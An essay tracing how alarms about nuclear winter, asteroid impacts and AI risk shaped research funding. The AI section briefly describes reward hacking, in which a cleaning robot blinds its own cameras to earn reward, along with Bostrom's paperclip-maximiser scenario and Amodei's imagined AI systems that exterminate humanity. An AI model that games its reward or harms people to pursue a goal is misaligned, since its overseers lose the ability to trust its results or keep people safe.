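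## Nuclear winter and asteroid impacts: two global alarms with different results

In the early 1980s scientists described two global catastrophes that might never happen and, unlike the Y2K bug, had no set date on which everyone could see how bad they were. Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests, and so could dust from a large asteroid impact. The physics was similar, and some of the same people worked on both. But research on nuclear winter flourished for only a few years and has only partly recovered. The search for asteroids became a permanent government programme and has led to a successful deflection test.

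### Dinosaurs and volcanoes

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel argued in *Science* that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had measured the iridium in a thin layer of clay dating from the extinction. The metal is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, and at Gubbio in Italy the clay held about 30 times as much of it as the surrounding rock.

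This let them estimate the asteroid's size. The Italian layer had about 8 billionths of a gram of extra iridium under each square centimetre, which would total about 40,000 tonnes if the layer covered the whole Earth. Stony meteorites contain about half a gram of iridium per tonne, so that much iridium would come from about 80 billion tonnes of asteroid. The group assumed only about a fifth of the material rose high enough to spread worldwide, which implied an asteroid roughly 7 km across. Danish clay had more iridium, and they settled on 10 km, give or take 4. They thought the dust had stayed in the air for several years and stopped plants from growing.

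The scientists who proposed nuclear winter came to it partly by studying volcanoes. The astronomer Carl Sagan worked with James Pollack and Brian Toon of NASA to calculate how much the dust from a large eruption should cool the Earth. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, reports that the answer was usually a fraction of a degree, which agreed well with measurements. The three then joined Richard Turco, who had studied nuclear weapons for years. In 2025 Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock published a book on asteroid impacts and nuclear winter. Robock (2025), in *Earth in Flames*, told colleagues he hoped the book would remind the world of the dangers of nuclear arsenals.

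### From burning cities to failed harvests

In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) break the theory into a chain of steps. A nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings over a wide area. If there is plenty to burn and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends smoke up in a tall column. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher, a process scientists call self-lofting.

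The smoke's effect depends heavily on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up, has almost no rain, so soot can remain there for years and spread around the world. The ground below cools, and rainfall decreases because less water evaporates.

Smoke dims light exponentially. If one layer lets through a tenth of the sunlight, two such layers let through only a hundredth. A modest error in the estimated amount of smoke can therefore change the prediction from a dull day to near darkness. Scientists must also estimate which targets an enemy would hit, how much of each city would burn and how black the smoke would be, and each estimate adds uncertainty.

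### Sagan's campaign

In June 1982, Paul Crutzen, a chemist in West Germany, and John Birks of the University of Colorado drew attention to the smoke a nuclear war would produce in a Swedish environmental journal. Congress held a hearing that September. GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986) records that early in 1983 the Department of Defense asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the effects of nuclear war on the atmosphere, and paid for the study. Expert concern had therefore reached Congress and the Pentagon before most of the public had heard of the danger.

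Sagan, already famous for the television series *Cosmos*, described nuclear winter on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers. The technical paper, by Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, did not appear in *Science* until 23 December. Scientists call it TTAPS, after the authors' initials. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* calls the popular press a very unorthodox medium for such an announcement.

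The publicity was planned in advance. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports that a public-relations firm had been working since April 1983, and that a conference on the findings followed the *Parade* article. The American invasion of Grenada seemed to compete for news coverage, but one publicist thought it had helped, because military restrictions soon left reporters there with nothing to write about and they came home looking for another story.

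*Nuclear winter* estimated in its abstract that, in many scenarios for a war of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust could cut average light levels to a few percent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. (A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tonnes of TNT.) In one scenario, even 100 megatons was enough to cool the land by 20 to 40°C. A companion paper by Sagan and a group of biologists said that human extinction could not be excluded.

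In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) argued for reducing the world's strategic arsenals to "a small percentage" of their size. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Within a few weeks, Sagan had presented a calculation with stated assumptions, a vision of catastrophe and a proposal to dismantle most of the American deterrent.

### The milder results

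TTAPS used a simple computer model that averaged conditions over the whole globe and treated the planet as either all land or all ocean. The model therefore couldn't account for the way winds carry some of the oceans' large store of heat over the continents. It also ignored the seasons and dealt crudely with how rain removes smoke. TTAPS acknowledged these weaknesses and asked for more research.

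The National Academy's study, published in December 1984, found the theory plausible but too uncertain to support any confident figure. GAO's summary gives the fall in summer temperatures in the Academy's main case as 50 to 77°F, which appears to be a conversion error. A fall of 10 to 25°C equals 18 to 45°F, and the higher figures result from converting 10 and 25°C as thermometer readings.

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research used a three-dimensional model with realistic continents and oceans. Their 1986 paper, *Nuclear winter reappraised*, reported summer cooling very roughly a third of the original estimate and suggested that the result would be more like autumn than winter. They wrote that the most apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". But they thought the danger remained. Cold weather in July can destroy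 a crop without a freeze, and famine could still kill more people than the bombs.

The theory's standing suffered anyway. In *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), Russell Seitz, one of its most persistent critics, collects some of the harshest reactions, including a 1986 comment in *Nature* in which the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel accused the field of lacking scientific integrity. Seitz chose his quotations to argue against the theory, and later work supported it more than he suggests. According to Scouras and colleagues, improved models from the early 1990s still predicted that a large war would cool the land by 10 to 20°C on average.

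### What the government paid for

In February 1984, less than four months after the *Parade* article, President Reagan's science adviser asked for a research plan covering several government agencies. The scientists who drafted it offered the White House a choice of budgets for fiscal year 1986.

| Option | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Spending in fiscal 1985 | 3.5 |
| No increase | 3.5 |
| Middle option | 7.5 |
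| Highest option | 14.0 |
| Approved | 5.5 |

The Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Science Foundation had to take the extra $2 million from their other work. Measuring the smoke from one large fire could cost $400,000 to $1 million, so the increase would pay for only a few such experiments. The programme had no full-time manager, although its drafters had asked for one, and no committed budget after the first year.

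The White House science office told GAO that examining the policy implications of nuclear winter gave the theory more validity than it deserved, and asked GAO to remove the list of funding options from its report. GAO refused to change its treatment of the policy questions.

Military planners made little use of the research. In 1985, a study for the Pentagon found that they did not consider how much smoke a target would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Politicians mostly saw the theory as support for what they already believed. Sagan wanted deep cuts in weapons, while Reagan cited nuclear winter to argue for missile defence. Some people credit the theory with encouraging the arms reductions of the late 1980s, but Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence of this.

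### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, as American-led forces fought to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraqi troops began setting fire to Kuwaiti oil wells. On the television programme *Nightline*, Sagan compared the likely effects to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which had led to crop failures and hunger in Europe and North America. He said this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia.

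A week later Sagan gave a fuller forecast in a Los Angeles Times article, *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991). Smoke might cover 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere, and frost might destroy the Asian rice crop. Sagan admitted that nobody could be certain of this, but thought it likely enough to affect both sides' war plans.

Other scientists disagreed at the time. The British Meteorological Office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, expected strong local cooling but little global effect. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, the leader of the Livermore group compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

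They were much closer than Sagan. Zimmer (1992) reports that temperatures in Kuwait were at times about 11°C below normal and that Bahrain had its coldest May on record, but the Asian monsoon still arrived. In 1992, the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* said the fires had "burned" Sagan.

Hobbs and Radke's *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* describes flights by two research aircraft in May and June 1991, when the wells were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day. Near the Gulf, the smoke absorbed three-quarters or more of the sunlight, but it never rose above about 6 km, less than half the height at which the stratosphere begins there. The fires produced about a twentieth of the soot in some worst-case forecasts. Nearly a third of the smoke's mass was salt from brine that came up with the oil, and the particles attracted water, so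 clouds and rain removed them within days.

The failure damaged Sagan more than the theory. Turco pointed out that the fires made less than 1 percent of the smoke expected from a nuclear war and were too weak to push it very high. Soot from oil was a more specific problem. Nuclear winter calculations assumed that burning oil turned about 6 percent of its mass into soot and that oil would supply 34 percent of all the soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 1.6 and 2.8 percent in two pools of burning oil, which are more like wartime fires than the wells were. Using their average of 2.2 percent would reduce the total soot in those calculations by only about a fifth.

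Nuclear winter research had declined well before the Kuwait oil fires of 1991. The number of major papers peaked soon after TTAPS and was down to one or two a year by 1987. The fires therefore do not explain the decline, though they probably made it easier for researchers to leave the subject alone. The Soviet Union also collapsed in 1991, large nuclear wars came to seem unlikely, and by 1994 the work had essentially stopped.

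### A partial revival

The research started again in 2007, when Toon, Robock and colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found average global cooling of about 1.25°C and 10 percent less precipitation. The same group estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could still cool the world by 7 to 8°C.

Much of the money now came from outside the US government. The early grants came from the National Science Foundation but were not specifically for nuclear winter. A Swiss foreign ministry task force, a Swedish physicians' group opposed to nuclear weapons and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for later studies.

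The American weapons laboratories then returned to the subject. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos simulated the fires in detail and found that the India–Pakistan war would have little lasting effect on the climate. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos researchers had assumed too little fuel and left out firestorms. In 2020 a Livermore team found that the smoke would rise higher than Los Alamos had predicted, but that its effects would fade sooner than Robock's group thought.

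Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists' employers have long shaped this dispute, because weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy that nuclear winter would discredit. The pattern is real but has important exceptions. Livermore's 1983 study was in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS, according to a National Security Archive briefing reposted by Portside, even though the laboratory's founder, Edward Teller, was looking for ways to refute the theory. The 2020 Livermore result does not fully fit the pattern either.

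Congress ordered a new review in 2021, and the weapons agency that oversees both laboratories paid for it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did no modelling of its own. It found existing modelling insufficient and poorly organised, and called for groups to run their models on the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists do. Scientists were still asking for measurements of how cities burn, forty years after the first budget plan. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

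### Making asteroids respectable

The Alvarez paper made asteroid impacts a serious subject for geologists, but planning for the next one still sounded like science fiction, and astronomers complained of a "giggle factor". The hazard was also hard to compare with ordinary dangers, because no one in recorded history had died in a large impact.

Asteroid researchers answered doubts about the threat by calculating the risk to an individual. If an asteroid big enough to kill a quarter of humanity hits the Earth once every 500,000 years, a person's chance of dying this way in a given year is one in two million. That risk is small, but not obviously less serious than others that governments spend money on.

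In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed within about 700,000 km of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. The following year, Congress asked NASA for two studies, one on detecting such objects and one on deflecting or destroying them. NASA published the detection study, *The Spaceguard Survey*, in 1992. It was named after the warning system that humanity builds in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* after an asteroid destroys part of Italy.

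Apart from its name, the report was undramatic. It concentrated on asteroids over 1 km wide, which could disrupt the global climate. At the rate astronomers were then finding them, a nearly complete list would take centuries. Six new telescopes, costing about $50 million plus $10 million a year, could finish it in about 25 years. An asteroid on a collision course usually passes fairly near the Earth many times first, so the survey would probably give decades of warning.

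Congress did not fund the telescopes. David Morrison, the astronomer who led the study, said in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that in the early 1990s there had been "very little recognition or support" outside the congressional committee he was addressing.

In March 1993, astronomers discovered the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, already in more than 20 pieces, and calculated that the pieces would hit Jupiter in July 1994. People around the world watched the impacts through telescopes. Some impacts left dark marks as wide as the Earth, which could be seen with small telescopes at home. That same week, the House committee asked NASA for a plan to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects (NEOs) over 1 km within ten years. A group under Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, worked out the details, including a suggested five-year budget, in NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report*.

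### A false alarm and two films

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would come within about 50,000 km of the Earth in October 2028. He said a collision was "not entirely out of the question", and the announcement made front-page news. Within a day, astronomers found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, and the additional observations showed it would miss by nearly a million kilometres. Scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had already calculated from the original data that the chance of a collision was practically zero.

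The mistake was embarrassing, but it did not discredit the subject the way Kuwait helped to discredit nuclear winter. Anyone with the data could check the orbit, and the correction came before people could take sides. Astronomers then agreed to check one another's calculations before announcing a danger, and in 1999 they adopted a ten-point scale for explaining impact risks to the public. They used it in early 2025, when the estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, would hit the Earth in 2032 briefly reached 3.1 percent. NASA published the changing odds, which fell to almost nothing within about a week.

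Two disaster films followed the XF11 alarm. *Deep Impact*, about a comet, opened on 8 May 1998 with Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker among its scientific advisers. In *Armageddon*, which opened on 1 July, oil drillers are sent to blow up an asteroid the size of Texas with 18 days' notice. No asteroid that large crosses the Earth's path, and astronomers would have seen it long ago. On 21 May, a NASA official told Congress that the agency would find 90 percent of kilometre-sized near-Earth objects within ten years. NASA set up an office for the work that summer and roughly doubled its spending on the search, to about $3 million a year.

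NASA met the goal slightly late. In 2011 scientists using its WISE space telescope estimated that there were about 980 near-Earth asteroids over 1 km and that astronomers had found 93 percent of them. None of those found was due to hit the Earth in the next century. In 2005 Congress had set a harder target of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects over 140 metres by 2020. By 2025 astronomers had found a little under half.

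### Budgets and the DART test

NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency's spending on near-Earth objects had risen from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. It reached about $150 million in 2019, much of it for the DART spacecraft. For 2024, NASA requested about $250 million, mainly to build NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will find asteroids by their heat. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science spending by nearly half but kept the telescope. The nanomaterial safety programmes fared much worse in that year's proposal.

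The United States has done most of this spending. At a 2002 workshop, several speakers complained that few other countries spent much on the hazard and that nobody was searching from the Southern Hemisphere, according to Spaceflight Now's *Perspective on asteroid threat evolving*.

DART tested whether a collision could change an asteroid's path. On 26 September 2022 the spacecraft, which weighed a little under 600 kg, struck Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, at about 6 km a second. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect from Earth by timing its orbit. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. The collision shortened the 11-hour-55-minute orbit by 33 minutes.

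When the DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, the impact threw rubble back into space, and the recoil provided most of the push. Dimorphos gained about 3.6 times as much momentum as the spacecraft alone could have given it. The figure might differ for a harder asteroid or one without loose rubble. DART moved asteroid deflection from paper designs to a measured test, though it did not show that people could stop every asteroid, especially one found late.

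### Why one programme lasted

Asteroid researchers had firmer evidence than nuclear winter researchers. The Moon is covered with craters, and in 1991 geologists identified a huge crater in Mexico as the site of the impact proposed in the Alvarez theory. Researchers can also predict an asteroid's path using well-understood laws of motion. Nuclear winter, however, depends on a chain of uncertain steps that nobody can safely test as a whole. Researchers can check one step by studying forest or oil fires, but critics can always argue that a city would burn differently.

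The asteroid survey also had a countable task, so a member of Congress who asked about progress could get a percentage. The National Academies, by contrast, called the number of recommendations in their own nuclear report "daunting" and did not say which should come first.

Funding alone does not explain the different results. The nuclear winter programme received $5.5 million in 1986, more than NASA spent on its asteroid search in 2009, even before adjusting for inflation. The asteroid search succeeded on a small budget partly because it could borrow equipment. Its most productive project around 2000 used a telescope design the Air Force had developed to track satellites.

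Both subjects had a dramatic event that the public could watch. Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter in the predicted week and did more visible damage than many astronomers had expected. The Kuwait oil fires affected the climate much less than Sagan had predicted. The public could not be expected to know that the comet was a much fairer test of the warnings about impacts than the fires were of nuclear winter.

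The nuclear winter theory also threatened powerful people's interests. If Sagan was right, a successful first strike might starve the country that launched it, and much of the American arsenal was worse than useless. Asteroids gave some of the institutions behind that arsenal a new job. NASA's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop* records that Los Alamos hosted the 1992 meeting on how to deflect or destroy them. Teller attended and favoured very large bombs. A 1993 workshop report, *The Collision of an Asteroid or Comet with the Earth*, gave a military reason for the research, which was that a small asteroid exploding in the air during a crisis might look like a nuclear attack. Sagan was less comfortable with this alliance, and in 1994 he and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned that any system able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

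Nuclear winter research threatened nuclear policy, but the government still funded it in the 1980s, mostly through the Defense and Energy departments. The threat had more effect on how much they spent, who controlled the programme and whether anyone used the findings. The end of the Cold War is a simpler explanation for why the work then stopped.

### How much the publicity added

The films probably added little. Congress had asked for an asteroid study in 1990 and for the 90 percent target in 1994, four years before *Deep Impact*, and the Air Force telescope was already starting work. The films and XF11 may have hurried NASA into a public commitment, and perhaps brought it an extra $1 million or $2 million a year. But eleven years later the budget was still only $4 million. The large increases began when President Obama proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid. They continued after an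 object about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 and injured some 1,500 people.

Sagan's publicity had a larger effect, both good and bad. The Academy study and the first research at the weapons laboratories were under way before his *Parade* article appeared, so nuclear winter would have received some serious attention without the publicity. The campaign very likely sped up the White House research plan and may partly account for the extra $2 million in 1986. It also prompted other scientists to examine TTAPS closely, and their scrutiny exposed its worst errors within three years.

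The public warning about nuclear winter also let opponents of arms control treat the science as an argument for disarmament, and Sagan's own recommendations made this easy. A quieter announcement would not have removed the conflict, since anyone who read the *Science* paper could see what it implied for nuclear strategy. But it might have helped people take the milder results seriously. After a warning of possible extinction, a prediction of a summer 10°C colder than normal sounded like a retraction, although that much cooling could still have starved hundreds of millions of people.

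## Artificial intelligence: from science-fiction associations to funded institutes

Carl Sagan's forecast of nuclear winter began with a calculation that other scientists could check. For decades, people who worried about artificial intelligence (AI) had only arguments, and novels and films described the danger more vividly. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer one. This would set off an "intelligence explosion", so people would need to know how to control the first machine. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew.

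By 2026 private funders expected to spend well over $1 billion a year on AI safety. Alarm clearly helped at the start, but most of the money came after AI systems had become far more capable, so the effect of the warnings is hard to isolate.

### The panel that wanted to reassure people

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked leading researchers to consider where their field was heading. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, who later became a prominent critic of alarm about AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, partly to evoke the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA held there. But the biologists had met during a moratorium on experiments that already worked, while many AI researchers thought their field was moving disappointingly slowly.

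The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that had examined these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted technical work on what "intelligence explosion" would mean.

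The panel's co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist". This fits the discredit hypothesis, since experts who thought a safety problem deserved research also wanted to distance themselves from the people who talked about it most. However, some panellists thought growing public concern, encouraged by a book and a forthcoming film about the "singularity", was part of the background to their study. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-term Stanford project of that name to the panel.

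About five years after the panel met, a good fraction of AI researchers had become more concerned. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman attributes this mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear. He also lists faster hardware, more data and heavy commercial investment as reasons, but not public warnings.

### A frightening year and a calm letter

Several famous people gave such warnings in 2014. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine far cleverer than people might destroy humanity while pursuing almost any goal. In his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclips. The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book and told an audience at MIT that AI developers were "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end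 of the human race". Newspapers often illustrated reports of these warnings with the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films.

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, took a quieter approach. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers and people worried about AI to a conference in Puerto Rico and kept journalists out. It then published an open letter that emphasized the benefits of AI, asked for research on avoiding "pitfalls", and did not mention extinction. The letter came with a list of research questions. Thousands of people signed it, including many leading researchers who would probably not have endorsed Musk's remark about demons.

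Musk gave the institute $10 million within days. That July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which also published Muehlhauser's study of nanotechnology. He had begun that study partly with AI in mind.

Of the AI episodes, this one best supports the attention hypothesis. A donor read an alarming book, repeated its message more alarmingly, and funded technical research less than a year later. But the researchers accepted the money on the terms set out in the calmly worded letter, and advances in machine perception had already begun to change their minds.

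In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave machine-learning researchers problems they could work on. They wrote that extreme scenarios about superintelligence were not needed to discuss accidents and could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Their main example was a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras, a fault known as reward hacking. It might also knock over a vase because its reward does not penalize the damage, or push a wet mop into an electrical socket while learning by trial and error.

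These are expert concerns as this history uses the term, because researchers can build a simulated robot and count how often each fault occurs. The reward problem resembles a smaller version of Bostrom's paperclip problem, since in both a machine satisfies its instructions in a way that nobody wanted. The authors described the same mechanism without the end-of-the-world scenario, much as Vicki Colvin had made nanoparticle toxicity attractive to chemists by calling it "safety by design".

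### An alarm about a text generator

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research organisation, announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. In many headlines, GPT-2 became a machine "too dangerous to release", and some researchers accused OpenAI of hype.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, starting with a version that had 124 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, and ending in November 2019 with the full version, which had 1.5 billion. In the meantime, Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of articles GPT-2 had written. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the next largest version's 6.72. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full version's output, and reported no strong evidence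 of misuse.

The delay therefore produced some useful measurements with little downside. But GPT-2 also gave sceptics an easy example of a false alarm, because soon anyone could download the supposedly dangerous program and find that it often wrote nonsense. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

### The letters of 2023 and Britain's institute

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, much less calm than the first. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory announced a pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading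 scientists and company heads, that put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Britain responded faster than most countries, but its programme predated both letters. On 13 March 2023, the government promised a taskforce on large AI models, mainly to strengthen the country's own abilities in the technology. It gave the taskforce £100 million in April. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street's account mentioned "existential threats". In June he chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

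So alarm probably did not create the budget, but it very likely changed its purpose. Without the warnings, the same money might have gone into building a British chatbot. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's purpose was to examine the most advanced systems so that progress would not surprise Britain or the world.

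The institute's funding continued after the initial fear subsided. DSIT (2025), the department responsible for it, planned a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is half the £240 million already planned for the four years from 2026/27, although the announcement includes no timetable for spending it.

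Recent events seem to have driven the increase more than old warnings did. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing put governments under pressure to act.

### Money and people

Private funders now spend much more than the British government. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments for technical safety, security and building up the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, and the totals below are sums of its estimates.

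| Year | Funding | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute grants | about 7 |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | 168 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | 351 |
| 2025 | Funders in Manifund's list | about 570 |
| 2026, expected | Coefficient Giving | over 1,000 |
| 2026, expected | Funders in Manifund's list | about 1,850 |

The Manifund totals are rough. They include some money twice, because a few funders on the list give to others, and they cover policy work as well as research. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. But these problems are far too small to explain the growth since 2015.

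Coefficient Giving attributes its budget increase to rapid progress in AI, the spread of AI programs that write software, AI companies' revenue and its staff's experience with the products. It also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. It does not credit public warnings. Its explanation suggests that AI capabilities now drive the budget, though it could act quickly only because it had already spent years on the subject.

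Researchers are harder to count. According to one estimate, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 100 on related policy and advocacy. By September 2025 the estimates were about 600 and 500. They cover only organisations known for safety work, so they miss many university researchers and most Chinese groups. They also include only 50 technical staff at the British institute, AISI, which reports more than 100.

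The number of technical researchers began to grow quickly around 2020, well before the letters of 2023, while growth in policy and advocacy sped up around 2023. This would make sense if better AI models attracted researchers and public alarm attracted campaigners. The number of newcomers is still growing, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to complete research fellowships in 2026.

Some of this money traces back to the warnings. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has credited Yudkowsky's essays with drawing him into the subject. Tallinn helped to found the Future of Life Institute and has paid for most of the grants made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Manifund, the fund has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, when almost nobody else worked on the problem.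 He and the institute's president, Nate Soares, were among 15 evaluators confirmed for Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expected to grant about $45 million in its first round.

But Yudkowsky's warnings also seem to have helped AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in advanced AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman may have been teasing a critic, but warnings like Yudkowsky's could plausibly have this effect. Saying that a machine could take over the world implies that it would be powerful, and some listeners will want to build it first.

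### Amodei's complaint

Ten years after *Concrete Problems*, Amodei was running Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. On 26 January 2026, he published an essay about the risks of very capable AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that some of the least sensible people got the most attention in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media posts. He thinks they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. He says a backlash was inevitable, and the subject became polarised and gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than its dangers, although the danger was closer.

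The politics of AI safety changed in 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office in January. In February, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

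It is harder to show that sensational warnings caused this change. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur and that he blames the backlash on people who were trying to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei's essay also gives a simpler explanation, which is that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and the money makes even modest rules hard to establish. Companies and politicians would have had that motive even without sensational warnings.

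The backlash also damaged regulation much more than it damaged safety research. Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled in 2025, the year of Vance's speech. The British institute dropped "Safety" from its name but kept most of its budget. Amodei's complaint is therefore more convincing about laws than about his own company's research.

Amodei has a mixed record as a judge of alarming essays. In a footnote, he says that Bill Joy's essay on grey goo and other dangers had a "profound impact" on him when it came out. He still finds it too pessimistic, but calls the issues it raised "surprisingly prescient". His own essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is meant to "jolt people awake". Its scenarios include AI systems that decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or because the systems think they are playing a video game. Amodei would reply that he states his uncertainty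 and asks for limited rules. That is a fair distinction, but a newspaper could easily make a frightening headline from those examples.

Other critics object to the subject as well as the tone. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to encourage regulation that would hurt competitors who give their models away. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that talk of all-powerful future AI helps companies avoid questions about what they do now.

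*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and finds several weak. The first step is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and made people afraid. The next step is also uncertain, because more investment in AI need not mean less attention to its harms. Ng's charge is further weakened because many of the people who gave the warnings were academics with no AI product to protect, although the company heads who signed the 2023 statement did have products.

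### The charge of crying wolf

Some people think the warnings have been wrong too often. At a *New York Times* event in late 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world". The journalist Kevin Roose added that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

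Guo's history looks wrong. Victorian doctors did worry that the shaking of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded safer electrical wiring after fatal accidents, but these were fears of local harm. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, which is very sceptical of technological doom, finds no popular fear of it until after the First World War, when many commentators expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. Later, people expected the same of radioactive fallout, overpopulation and pollution. The article concedes that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning, but argues that the long series shows people are more eager to expect an apocalypse than events justify.

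The series of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to add it to the list, so survivors will always find that such predictions have failed. Some of the other predictions may have failed because people acted on them (the preparedness paradox). Rich countries, for example, reduced pollution in the 1970s by requiring filters and better landfills. These past failures therefore can't settle whether the AI warnings are right.

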